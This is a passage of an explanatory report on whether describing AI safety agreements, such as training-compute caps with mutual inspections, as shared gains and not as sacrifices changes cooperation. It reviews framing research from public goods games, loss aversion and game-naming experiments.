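# Does presenting AI safety agreements as mutual gains instead of sacrifices change cooperation?

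## What does it mean to present an agreement as a gain or as a sacrifice?

An AI safety agreement commits governments or companies to limits on how they develop or release artificial intelligence. The most demanding proposals would slow, limit or pause the development or release of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. This report calls all such commitments "restraint". Restraint has drawbacks for whoever practises it, such as a weaker product, a later launch or a smaller lead over a rival. It may also have benefits, mainly a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Anyone trying to win signatures therefore has to decide whether to emphasise the drawbacks or the benefits. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of decision, known as framing, for decades. A frame is a way of describing a choice that leaves its options and outcomes unchanged.

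In a hypothetical agreement, two states promise that no company on their territory will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and each admits the other's inspectors to its data centers. A minister could present this as a sacrifice by telling parliament, "We are giving up our largest models and letting foreign inspectors into our data centers, because the other side will do the same." The minister could also present it as a gain by saying, "Both countries will be safer from an accident that neither could contain, and each will be able to check on the other." Both speeches describe the same agreement, and both can be true. Would the second speech lead more people to support the agreement, more states to sign it, or more companies to keep to it?

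### Four meanings of "mutual gains"

Advice to present a deal as mutual gains can refer to four different changes, which the invented agreement illustrates.

| What the speaker changes | Without the change | With the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The point of comparison | "We will train smaller models than we had planned." | "We will train larger models than we do today." |
| The effect on others that the speaker stresses | "If we break the cap, we endanger our neighbor." | "If we keep the cap, we protect our neighbor." |
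| The name of the relationship | "An arms control deal with a rival" | "A safety partnership" |
| The terms | A cap and inspections | A cap, inspections and shared medical AI technology |

Only the first three rows are framing. The shared technology in the last row is something the parties receive, and a state that signs to get it may not care how the agreement is described. Negotiators often add benefits to a deal and describe it more favorably at the same time, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change mattered.

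### Reference points and loss aversion

The table's first row relies on an idea from Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984). They argued that people usually judge small outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, rather than in terms of their total wealth. They also argued that a loss weighs more heavily with people than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. Most undergraduates in one sample refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30. Estimates of the strength of loss aversion vary. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, which means a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain.

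With that number, a change in the reference point can reverse a decision. Suppose a state's AI industry earns 80 units this year. Next year it would earn 100 without the agreement and 90 with it, and the agreement would also bring extra security worth 15. In plain totals, signing gives 105 and refusing gives 100, so the state should sign. Now let a loss-averse minister start from the 100 that the industry had planned on. Signing means a loss of 10 and a gain of 15, which comes to (−10 × 1.955) + 15 = −4.55, while refusing comes to zero. The minister refuses. A minister who starts from this year's 80 counts signing as two gains worth 25 and refusing as a gain of 20, and signs. (The example assumes that people weigh money and security separately, which they may not.)

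How freely a speaker can move the reference point depends partly on what sets it. Kahneman and Tversky mostly took it to be the status quo, and later economists proposed that it is what a person expects to get. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) tested the expectations theory with 1,524 participants in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. In one of their two experiments, people decided how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a line and a 50% chance of receiving a fixed sum regardless of how much they had done. The fixed sum was likely to be $20 in one condition and likely to be nothing in the other. Someone who compares earnings only with the status quo should do the same amount of work in both conditions. The change in expectations tended to affect how much participants worked more strongly the more loss-averse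 they were, as the expectations theory predicts, though the theory did not explain all of their behavior.

If expectations set the reference point, a company that has already raised money for a larger training run will probably see the cap as a loss, however the minister describes it. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also found that only about three quarters of their participants were loss-averse. The remaining quarter gave more weight to gains, and the researchers cite other work that put this group as high as 59% in the general population. So a rewording that depends on loss aversion will probably persuade some people, have no effect on others, and perhaps make a few less willing to cooperate.

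### Games with the same payoffs and different descriptions

Researchers who study the other rows of the table mostly use games, because a game fixes exactly what each player receives. The commonest is the public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone, though keeping the money pays the individual more. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, used a small version with three players who hold 20 units each. The experimenter multiplies whatever is in the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally. If the players contribute a₁, a₂ and a₃, player 1 earns

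20 − a₁ + ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃).

Each unit in the pot returns half a unit to the person who contributed it and half a unit to each of the others. The contributor ends up half a unit worse off and the group half a unit better off. If all three contribute everything, each earns 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other two give everything earns 40 and leaves them with 20 each. That player is a free rider. (The game is "linear" because every unit has the same effect, however full the pot is.)

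An experimenter can describe this game in several ways without changing the payoffs. In a positive frame, the instructions explain that each unit a player contributes raises everyone else's earnings by half a unit. In a negative frame, each player receives an extra 20 units at the start, and the instructions explain that each unit a player keeps lowers everyone else's earnings by half a unit. Any given combination of choices produces the same earnings in both frames. Give and take frames differ in a separate way, which is whether players cooperate by adding to an empty pot or by leaving units in a full one. Some experiments change both kinds of framing at once, so readers cannot tell from the results which one made the difference.

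AI safety has at least some of this structure. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that a company pays for its own safety measures while everyone benefits, so companies and states both have a reason to leave the effort to others. It is disputed whether restraint also has this structure. This matters because two other games lead to quite different predictions about how wording affects cooperation.

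Both have two players, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are what one player earns.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: defect | 8 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player one unit more whatever the other player does. But if both defect, they earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would earn by both cooperating. In the stag hunt, using payoffs from Dufwenberg and colleagues, a player does best by making the same choice as the other player. Cooperating is still risky because it earns nothing if the other player defects. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 9p on average and defecting earns 8p + 7(1 − p), so cooperating earns more on average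 only when p is above 7/8.

Dufwenberg and colleagues imagined giving this stag hunt two names, the "let's-get-9 game" and the "let's-get-7 game". The payoffs are the same, but a player who hears the first name may well expect the other to cooperate, and that expectation makes cooperation the profitable choice even for someone entirely selfish. A name is less likely to change how people play the prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player defects whatever they expect the other to do. Experimenters have run one prisoner's dilemma as both the "Community Game" and the "Wall Street Game" to see whether people play it differently. If they do, the name must be affecting something besides self-interest, such as a wish not to let the other player down.

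The same payoffs show why adding real benefits to an agreement differs from changing how it is presented. Suppose the two states are the players in the prisoner's dilemma, and they add a technology-sharing clause worth 2 units to each, which applies only if both keep to the cap. Mutual cooperation now pays each state 5 instead of 3. That is more than the 4 it would get by defecting against a cooperator, but defecting is still the better response to a defector. The clause has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Calling the original deal a partnership would not have changed any of the payoffs. Once the clause is in place, though, a name that raises each state's confidence in the other could matter much more than before.

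### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

In all these games the two descriptions are logically equivalent, so if one is true, the other is too. Competing descriptions in political speech usually aren't equivalent in this way. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, used this difference to separate two kinds of framing effect. Equivalence frames state the same fact in different ways, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. Emphasis frames draw attention to different considerations, as when one speaker treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety.

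The best-known example of equivalence framing is Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, in which an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people. One group of respondents chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths under the other. Only 22% of this group took the certain option. This reversal violates invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on the wording of the options. Some respondents answered both versions within a few minutes and still contradicted themselves, even after rereading the problems.

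Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that it is not always a mistake to react differently to two descriptions with the same logical content, because a speaker's choice of words can be evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose ministers who privately think an agreement gives up a lot call it a sacrifice 80% of the time, ministers who think it gives up little do so 30% of the time, and both call it a gain the rest of the time. A listener who began at even odds and hears "sacrifice" should now put the chance that the minister thinks it gives up a lot at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. A listener who hears "gain" should put it at about 22%. Sher and McKenzie think the evidence that wording conveys information in this way is strong where a speaker describes a single proportion, such as beef that is 75% lean or 25% fat. They are less sure that it explains choices between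 a certain outcome and a gamble, like the one in the disease problem.

The effect may also depend on what each version leaves out. "200 people will be saved" omits the deaths, and "400 people will die" omits the survivors. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 variants of such problems on samples of 906 and 521 people and traced part, but not all, of the effect to mismatches of this sort.

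Emphasis frames can inform people much more directly. The minister's two speeches are an example, since only one mentions protection from accidents. A listener who didn't know that inspections run in both directions learns this from the second speech, and may change sides for that reason alone. Emphasis can also work on people who learn nothing new. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students read a news report about a planned Klan rally at their university. Students whose version stressed free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those whose version stressed public order, because the versions changed how much importance they gave to each value. Flusberg and colleagues regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that carry different information. That seems right for emphasis frames, but it doesn't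 explain as well why respondents contradict themselves on the disease problem and still want to after rereading it.

A result about one kind of frame may not apply to another. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) attributed much of the confusion in the field to researchers using "framing" for three different things: describing a gamble in terms of gains or losses, describing a feature of an object favorably or unfavorably, and urging an action by citing either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it. An AI agreement could involve all three. A government may be weighing a safe future under a cap against a risky race, judging whether the cap is generous, and hearing appeals to sign, all at the same time.

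### What evidence would answer the question

A clean test of wording has three parts. The researcher assigns the wording at random, because governments that talk about partnership may be the ones that would have signed anyway. Payoffs stay fixed, so that the effect of a real benefit, such as shared technology, isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording. The outcome is something people do, such as contributing, accepting a deal or complying with it.

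The last requirement makes a large difference in practice. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. If a survey finds that people like a treaty more when it is described more warmly, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone would act differently. Laboratory games measure behavior, but usually with small stakes and players who don't answer to voters or shareholders. A controlled experiment on governments is nearly impossible because researchers can't randomly assign foreign ministries different versions of a treaty's preamble, so the evidence on governments has to come from history.

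Amsalem and Zoizner also found only small effects in studies where people saw competing frames. Opponents of a real AI treaty would call it a surrender while supporters called it a shared gain, so those smaller effects are probably the better guide to what a change of wording could achieve in public debate.

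## Do people contribute more when cooperation is described as helping others?

The same AI cap can be described as protecting a neighbor if we keep it or as endangering a neighbor if we break it. Andreoni (1994), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, tested a similar difference in wording in a public goods game. Students who read that contributing would help the rest of their group gave about twice as much as students who read that keeping their tokens would hurt it. Later researchers mostly agree that this effect exists, but they disagree about what happens when cooperating means holding back, as it would for states under an AI cap.

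### Andreoni's experiment

In ordinary public goods games, players put about half of their tokens into a shared pot in the first round and still put in 20% to 40% by the tenth. In experiments where players' choices harm one another, for instance by running down a shared resource, players tend to turn selfish quickly. Andreoni suspected that part of this difference came from how experimenters described the choice.

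In Andreoni's game, five players receive 60 tokens each and divide them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earns its owner one cent. A token in the group account earns half a cent for every member of the group, including the person who put it there. If a player keeps x tokens and contributes g, and the other four contribute G between them, the player earns

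x + ½g + ½G.

This is the positive frame, because the last term shows other people's contributions raising the player's earnings. To turn it into a negative frame, let K be the number of tokens that the other four keep. They hold 240 tokens between them, so G = 240 − K, and ½G = 120 − ½K. The player therefore earns

x + ½g − ½K + 120.

In the second formula, whatever the other players keep for themselves lowers the player's earnings. The 120 at the end keeps the two games equal. Andreoni paid it to the negative-frame students as "automatic" earnings of $1.20 a round, and without it they would have earned $1.20 less per round than the positive-frame students for the same choices. A player who keeps everything while the other four contribute everything earns 60 + 120 = 180 cents by the first formula and 60 − 0 + 120 = 180 by the second. If all five keep everything, each earns 60 by the first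 formula and 60 − 120 + 120 = 60 by the second. In both frames, moving one token into the group account costs the player half a cent and earns the other four half a cent each.

Andreoni recruited 80 students from intermediate economics classes for two sessions of 40 and randomly split each session between two rooms, one for each frame. The students played ten rounds, and a computer reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

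| | Positive frame | Negative frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens contributed, first round | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Tokens contributed, last round | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Tokens contributed, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Free riders, first round | 30% | 47.5% |
| Free riders, last round | 42.5% | 90% |
| Free riders, all rounds | 34.5% | 63.5% |

The gap appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen what others did, so it can't come only from players reacting to one another. It also didn't fade with practice. In one of the two negative-frame sessions, none of the 20 students contributed anything in the last round. Confusion is an unlikely cause, since only one of the 80 students failed a test of how the payoffs worked, and that student was in the positive frame.

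Someone who cares only about how much everyone earns should act the same way however the choice is described. Andreoni concluded that people must also care about the act itself, and that the pleasure of doing good (the "warm glow") is stronger than the discomfort of doing harm (the "cold prickle"). Other researchers have proposed explanations based on what players expect of one another.

The experiment may overstate what a change of wording would do in politics. In the negative frame, students read that putting tokens in the group account would not affect the other members. That is true once the formula includes the automatic earnings, but it is discouraging. Students in the positive frame read that the more the group invested, the more each member would earn, and they worked through examples of everyone sharing the returns. In politics, a minister who warns that breaking the cap would endanger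 a neighboring country wouldn't normally add that keeping it does that country no good.

### How well the result has held up

Later experiments have replicated the effect, though not for everyone and often at a smaller size. Park (2000), in *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, compared the two frames among people with different attitudes to their own and others' earnings. The negative frame lowered contributions overall, most clearly among individualists, but made no significant difference among people with a cooperative outlook. That would be good news for a minister trying to win over reluctant listeners, because the wording mattered most to the people least inclined to cooperate.

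In *Four Classic Public Goods Experiments* (Eckel, Harwell and Castillo, 2015), doctoral students reran four well-known studies, including one on framing, using the original instructions. Most results pointed in the same direction as the originals, but every effect was smaller and some were no longer statistically significant. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter also reproduced Andreoni's effect in a linear game.

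Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis, *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that positive framing significantly raised contributions. But only one title in its list of included studies mentions framing, and that study is Andreoni's. The estimate probably rests largely on the same 80 students, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. No later meta-analysis appears to have pooled the framing experiments on public goods games.

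### Helping and harming, giving and taking

Andreoni's negative frame does not model an agreement that asks people to hold back, because students under both frames divided 60 tokens between two accounts and nobody took anything out of a pot. Andreoni distinguished the experiment from older psychology studies that told some people to "give some" and others to "take some". The six such studies Andreoni counted showed no clear pattern: one found more cooperation when people gave, four found no significant difference, and one found slightly more cooperation when people took.

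In 2016 the economist Edward Cartwright argued that later researchers had lost sight of this distinction. Cartwright proposed describing every frame on three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Externality | The effect on others that the instructions stress | The benefit of contributing, or the harm of not contributing |
| Choice | What the player decides | How to divide units between two accounts, how many to give, or how many to take |
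| Initial allocation | Where the units start | In neither account, with the players, or in the pot |

Andreoni changed only the externality. Many later experimenters changed all three together, by comparing players who give to an empty pot and read about the benefits with players who take from a full pot and read about withdrawals. An experimenter can also change the task but keep the positive wording, by asking players to take from a full pot and telling them how much the whole group gains from each unit they leave in it.

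Cartwright sorted the published experiments by these dimensions, which resolved much of the disagreement. All three experiments that changed only the externality found significantly higher contributions under the positive frame. Few experiments that switched from giving to taking but kept the positive wording found much change in average contributions, and the results split about evenly over which task produced more. Most experiments that changed both found a strong effect, which Cartwright attributed to the wording. In two of the three exceptions, the negative frame led more players to contribute nothing or everything, without changing the average.

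Cartwright's claim was only about averages. Switching from giving to taking can still change what players expect of each other, how harshly they judge free riders and how many free riders there are.

In *Doing good or doing harm*, Khadjavi and Lange (2014) ran one of the experiments that changed both the wording and the task, and they added a version that did not follow from the give-take debate. In Hamburg, 160 students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each unit in the pot paid every member 0.4 units.

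| What players could do | Each player starts with | Pot starts with | Average in the pot at the end, per player | Players making the most selfish choice, first round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give only | 20 | 0 | 7.71 | 11% |
| Take only | 0 | 80 | 4.44 | 36% |
| Give or take | 12 | 32 | 7.23 | 20% |
| Give only, to a part-filled pot | 12 | 32 | 12.84 | 13% |

Players who could only take left considerably less in the pot than players who could only give. The evidence for that gap is somewhat weak, since two statistical tests on the group averages give p-values of 0.06 and 0.27. Players in the third row could reach the same outcomes as those in the first two, but they started in the middle and could give or take. On average, they left almost as much in the pot as players who could only give. Across the ten rounds, however, 45% of decisions in the give-or-take version were as selfish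 as the rules allowed, against 34% in the giving version. Since the averages were nearly equal, the remaining decisions in the give-or-take version must have been more generous.

The last row differs from the others because the players' options changed. When nobody could take from the 32 units already in the pot, 87.5% of players gave something in the first round. When players could also take, 65% gave, even though they had the same opportunities to give. Khadjavi and Lange suggest that people judge an action against everything else they could have done. If so, a player who could have taken from the pot may feel that leaving it alone is generous enough.

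Taking doesn't make people more selfish in every setting. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments on versions of this game and found that people were more generous when they took money from the other player than when they gave it. Ownership may explain the difference from the public goods game, because taking a particular person's money feels more like theft than taking from a common pot. A state that accepts a cap gives up its own computing power to protect shared safety, so the public goods game is probably the closer comparison.

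### Providing a good and maintaining one

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, tested holding back against contributing, and their results don't fit comfortably with Cartwright's. Their 704 participants, all students in Nottingham, played one of two versions of a four-person game. In the provision version, each player starts with 20 tokens and decides how many to put into an empty pot. In the maintenance version, the pot starts with 80 tokens and each player decides how many to withdraw, up to 20. A token outside the pot pays its owner 1 unit, and a token in the pot pays each of the four players 0.4. If a player contributes c or withdraws w, the earnings are

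provision: 20 − c + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions)

maintenance: w + 0.4 × (80 − everyone's withdrawals).

Contributing c tokens in one version is equivalent to withdrawing 20 − c in the other, so a player's earnings are always the same in both. Each player earns 32 if the pot ends up full and 20 if it ends up empty.

The shared pot ended up smaller when it started full (the maintenance version) than when participants had to fill it (the provision version), even though people's usual preference for leaving things as they are should have helped the full pot. When groups played once, the maintenance pot ended with an average of 23.8 tokens, 27% less than the 32.6 in the provision pot. It fell below 8 tokens in 23% of maintenance groups and in no provision group. Other participants played 27 rounds. In groups that stayed together, the pot averaged 10.6 tokens under maintenance and 16.9 under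 provision. In groups that changed every round, the pot fell to almost nothing in both versions.

To find out why, Gächter and colleagues had each participant fill in a table before the main game, stating how much they would contribute or withdraw for each possible average among the other three players. These answers could decide what participants earned, so they had a reason to take the task seriously. Conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, made up 64% of participants in the provision version and 42% in the maintenance version. Free riders made up 17% in the provision version and 28% in the maintenance version. A player who leaves the pot alone is therefore less likely to get others to follow than one who puts tokens in.

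The difference disappeared when players could punish each other. In a further experiment with 172 students, members of fixed groups could pay 1 unit to take 3 units away from another member, up to five times per target in each round. The pot averaged 43.1 tokens under maintenance and 44.1 under provision. Maintenance players punished low contributors more harshly, and punishment changed behavior more in that version, so holding back depended more on enforcement than contributing did.

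To estimate how large the gap is likely to be in general, Gächter and colleagues used their data to simulate 1,000 experiments with 60 people in each version, the typical size of earlier studies. The maintenance pot was smaller in 70% of them, and the median shortfall was 11%, well below the 27% in the one-shot game. About three in ten experiments of this size would therefore find no gap or a reversed one, which could explain why earlier findings looked so inconsistent.

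### Does the wording or the task cause the gap?

Cartwright and Gächter et al. offer competing explanations for the inconsistent results. Cartwright argues that taking seems to reduce cooperation more than giving does mainly because experimenters tend to describe taking in terms of harm. Gächter et al. argue that taking itself weakens cooperation, and that small experiments often miss the effect.

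The maintenance instructions mix positive and negative wording, so wording could account for some of the 27%, which would fit Cartwright's view. The instructions state that every member profits from what anyone leaves in the pot, which is positive. But participants decide how many tokens to withdraw, the earnings formula subtracts withdrawals, and the worked examples count them. Cartwright classified a frame as negative when its instructions concentrate on actions that harm others, such as withdrawing.

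In *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022), the same researchers first repeated the one-shot game online with 703 Americans. Participants contributed 52% of their tokens to the shared pool in the provision version and left 39% there in the maintenance version. The shares of conditional cooperators were 80% and 67%, respectively. This weakens Cartwright's case that average contributions barely change, because most of the experiments supporting it were much smaller.

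Another 586 people then rated how kind or unkind various choices were. They thought it kinder to fill the pot than to leave it full, and worse to refuse to fill it than to empty it, though the payoffs were the same. If leaving the pot full earns less gratitude, fewer people will feel they owe something in return, which fits the drop in conditional cooperators.

Another possible explanation was that the provision version is more confusing. Before playing, 696 new students answered eight questions about the payoffs and earned money for correct answers. In the provision version, 13% wrongly thought that someone trying to maximize their own earnings should contribute more when others do, compared with 5% in the maintenance version. Such players look like conditional cooperators when they may only be trying to make money. Leaving out everyone who gave a wrong answer about how to maximize individual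 or group earnings reduced the gap in conditional cooperators from 17 percentage points to 10, and the gap in free riders from 12 points to 11.

So confusion explains part of the difference, and it may explain more. Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström studied 2,042 Danes and found no statistically significant gap once they accounted for misunderstandings. But they tested understanding at the end of the experiment instead of the beginning, and their participants made more mistakes, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Governments have analysts to work out payoffs, so they might be less prone to such mistakes than participants in either study.

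Neither the 2017 nor the 2022 experiments varied the wording separately from the task. That would require maintenance players told that each token they leave in helps the group, maintenance players told that each token they withdraw harms it, and two matching groups of provision players. Until someone runs that comparison at scale, the best guess is that wording and task both matter. Wording may matter more, because Andreoni's negative frame reduced first-round contributions by about 40%, while the maintenance version reduced one-shot contributions by about a quarter in both countries. But Andreoni had only 80 participants, and the replications suggest that the true effect is smaller.

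### Agreements that ask parties to hold back

A cap on training runs looks more like maintaining a public good than providing one. States cooperate by not exceeding the cap, which protects something they already have, the absence of an AI disaster. Gächter and colleagues place limits on carbon emissions in the same category, and warn that conditional cooperation may be weaker there than researchers would expect from ordinary public goods games.

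This is a problem for the argument "we will hold back if you do", which the minister in the earlier example used. The argument works only if each side notices the other's restraint and feels somewhat obliged to match it. A state that decides against a large training run has nothing to show its rival, who may conclude that it never planned the run or couldn't afford it. Paying for a joint safety laboratory would be easier to see as friendly. If governments react at all like the people who rated kindness, they will give each other less credit for restraint than for contributions of equal value.

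The experiments suggest that the easiest way to deal with this is to describe holding back by the good it does. In the experiments that Cartwright reviewed, taking games with positive wording produced about the same average contributions as giving games, so "every run we forgo makes both countries safer" will probably work better than "every run we start puts both countries at risk".

A more speculative idea comes from the version of Khadjavi and Lange's game in which players could give or take. Suppose each state could carry out 20 very large training runs a year, and a treaty set the baseline at 12. A state that carried out fewer than 12 would be contributing to common safety, and one that carried out more would be drawing on it. The possible outcomes are the same as under a treaty that starts from 20 and requires cuts, or one that starts from zero and permits exceptions. In the Hamburg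 experiment, a middle starting point did as well on average as pure giving and clearly better than pure taking, but it also increased the share of completely selfish choices. Only a handful of states can train frontier models, so one completely selfish state could undo the agreement even if average cooperation were high.

Punishment raised contributions far more than any change of description did, quadrupling the pot in the maintenance game. An AI agreement would need inspections that reveal who has broken the cap, and penalties that others are willing to impose, to have the same kind of deterrent. But punishing someone cost the students only a few pence, while a government that imposed sanctions on a rival AI power would suffer substantial losses itself and might face retaliation.

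Every student in the Nottingham experiment knew that withdrawing a token would reduce each other player's payoff by exactly 0.4 units, so none had reason to doubt that restraint helped the others. Governments and companies may reject the claim that restraint in AI development protects others, because the real debate is dominated by disagreement over how much danger one more large training run creates, or whether it creates any.

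## Why does wording change cooperation, and when does it stop working?

Andreoni thought people contributed more under the positive frame because they enjoy doing good more than they dislike doing harm. Other economists think wording mainly changes what people expect others to do. Someone who reads that contributing helps the group may guess that the other players, who read the same thing, will contribute, and may then contribute too, to avoid taking advantage of them. For a minister seeking support for an AI cap, a good speech at home could be enough if wording changes what people want. If it changes what they expect, the speech will help only if each government thinks the other side has been persuaded too. It could even backfire where one side's cooperation makes cheating more profitable for the other.

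### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

The simplest experiments change only the name of the game. In 1974, Eiser and Bhavnani found that people cooperated more when told that a game represented "international negotiations" than when told it represented "economic bargaining" (cited in Eriksson and Strimling, 2014, *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game*).

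The best-known study is by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004). They had 48 male American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which they called the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the community name, according to a review of such experiments by Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*. In a second experiment, with 40 Israeli trainee pilots and the Hebrew names "Kommuna" and "Bursa", the difference was also large. People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions were useless, and the name mattered far more than they had expected.

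Pilots playing the Kommuna Game also reported expecting more cooperation from each other, which fits the idea that names change expectations. But in that game, and not in the other, pilots who expected their partner to cooperate in the first round were especially likely to cooperate themselves. The name may therefore also have changed how they wanted to treat a cooperative partner. It is hard to be sure, because players in a seven-round game also have to think about later rounds.

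### Separating wants from expectations

In a prisoner's dilemma, expectations can matter only to people who care about more than their own earnings. The economist Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues (2012) used a one-round version with these payoffs to each player, in Swedish kronor:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 50 | 5 |
| Defect | 80 | 20 |

Suppose a player feels guilty about defecting against someone who cooperated, and the guilt is as unpleasant as losing 45 kronor. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth only 80 − 45 = 35, which is less than the 50 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector is still better than cooperating, because it is worth 20 instead of 5. This player wants to do whatever the other player does, so the game has become a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth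 50p + 5(1 − p) and defecting is worth 35p + 20(1 − p). Cooperating is better when p is above one half. A name that raises p from 40% to 60% would therefore make this player cooperate without changing what the player cares about.

Ellingsen and colleagues first checked that the game's name affected cooperation. Among students in Stockholm who played against each other, 26.4% cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9% in the "Community Game". Another 220 students played with a partner whose choice was made by a computer, which cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. Of these students, 26.8% cooperated under the stock market name and 28.7% under the community name, a difference too small to be meaningful. If the community name simply made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation here too.

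This result also counts slightly against the expectations explanation. The students knew that the computer would copy real players, so anyone who expected more cooperation from people in the Community Game should have expected more from the computer too. The researchers favor the explanation that people want to be kind to those they believe are kind, and a partner whose move comes from a computer hasn't shown any kindness. If governments react similarly, a country that stays under a training cap because it can't buy enough chips will earn less goodwill than one that could exceed the cap and doesn't.

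A follow-up with 137 students tested whether people cooperate in a "community" to look good. The partner still had no say, but now learned the game's name and the other player's choice. The name again made no significant difference.

The most direct test came in a third study, in which 272 students played the game in turns. Second players stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so they didn't have to guess what the first player would do. The guilty player in the example would return cooperation under either name, because 50 is more than 35. If the community name made people want to cooperate more, more second players should have returned cooperation under that name. But the name made almost no difference to the choices of either second or first players.

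I would not treat this as settled, and

Ellingsen and colleagues called for a single experiment that compares simultaneous and sequential play. All the students in the third study came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the name had produced a gap of only 14 points in the first study. With about 68 second players under each name, the third study had roughly an even chance of detecting a gap of that size. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* also reports that asking players for their responses in advance draws their attention away from sharing equally and toward matching what the other player does, which could hide the effect of a name.

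The dictator game is a further test of whether wording works by changing expectations, because only one player makes a choice and doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Goerg and colleagues (2020) found that framing changed behavior in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game. Dreber and colleagues likewise found that changing the name of a dictator game did not change how much people gave. Flage's pooled analysis found that people were more generous when the choice was framed as taking than as giving, so some kinds of description probably do affect what people want. For names, the evidence favors the explanation that they change what people expect others to do.

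### Names that fail

If names work through expectations, they should fail when people associate them with the wrong behavior. This may have happened in a study by Dufwenberg and colleagues, where German participants contributed less to a public good under a "community" name than under neutral instructions, though the difference was not significant. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2014) mention in *Social framing and cooperation* that the word had negative associations for these participants. A word such as "partnership" could have the same problem in an AI agreement, especially after translation into several languages.

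Other failures have no obvious explanation. Brandts and Schwieren (2009) found no advantage for a community name over a stock exchange name, and De Haan and van Veldhuizen (2015) found less cooperation under a community name than under a banker name. Columbus and colleagues (2020) found only a modest advantage. The table uses figures from Bernold and colleagues' review, except that the participant count for Ellingsen and colleagues leaves out those whose partner had no say.

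| Experiment | Game | Participants | "Community" compared with | Difference in cooperation, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberman, Samuels and Ross | Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | Wall Street | +34.6 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 228 | Stock Market | +18.5 |
| Columbus and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 204 | Stock Exchange | +10.7 |
| Brandts and Schwieren | Public goods game | 93 | Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
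| De Haan and van Veldhuizen | Prisoner's dilemma | 52 | Banker | −8.9 |

The four prisoner's dilemma experiments show an average effect of about 14 points when weighted by number of participants, well under half of the original result. This rough figure suggests that the people who expected the name to matter less in 2004 were closer to right than they seemed at the time.

It is also unclear which people respond to wording. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013) report in *Gender differences in social framing effects* that women were highly sensitive to the name of a prisoner's dilemma and men were not. But Liberman, Samuels and Ross found their large effect in a group of men.

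### When other people's cooperation makes defecting pay

Expecting others to cooperate can make people more or less likely to cooperate themselves. If every other fishing boat stays in port, the one that goes out will catch more fish. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that one party's cooperation makes it more profitable for another to defect. With strategic complements, as in a stag hunt, one party's cooperation gives another more reason to cooperate.

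*Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* (Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, 2018) tested whether this difference limits the effect of wording. The study put 312 students at the University of Oslo in fixed groups of four and gave each student 60 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each group played one of three games under either a positive or a negative frame.

The linear game works like Andreoni's. Putting a token in the shared account always costs the contributor 20 units, whatever the others do.

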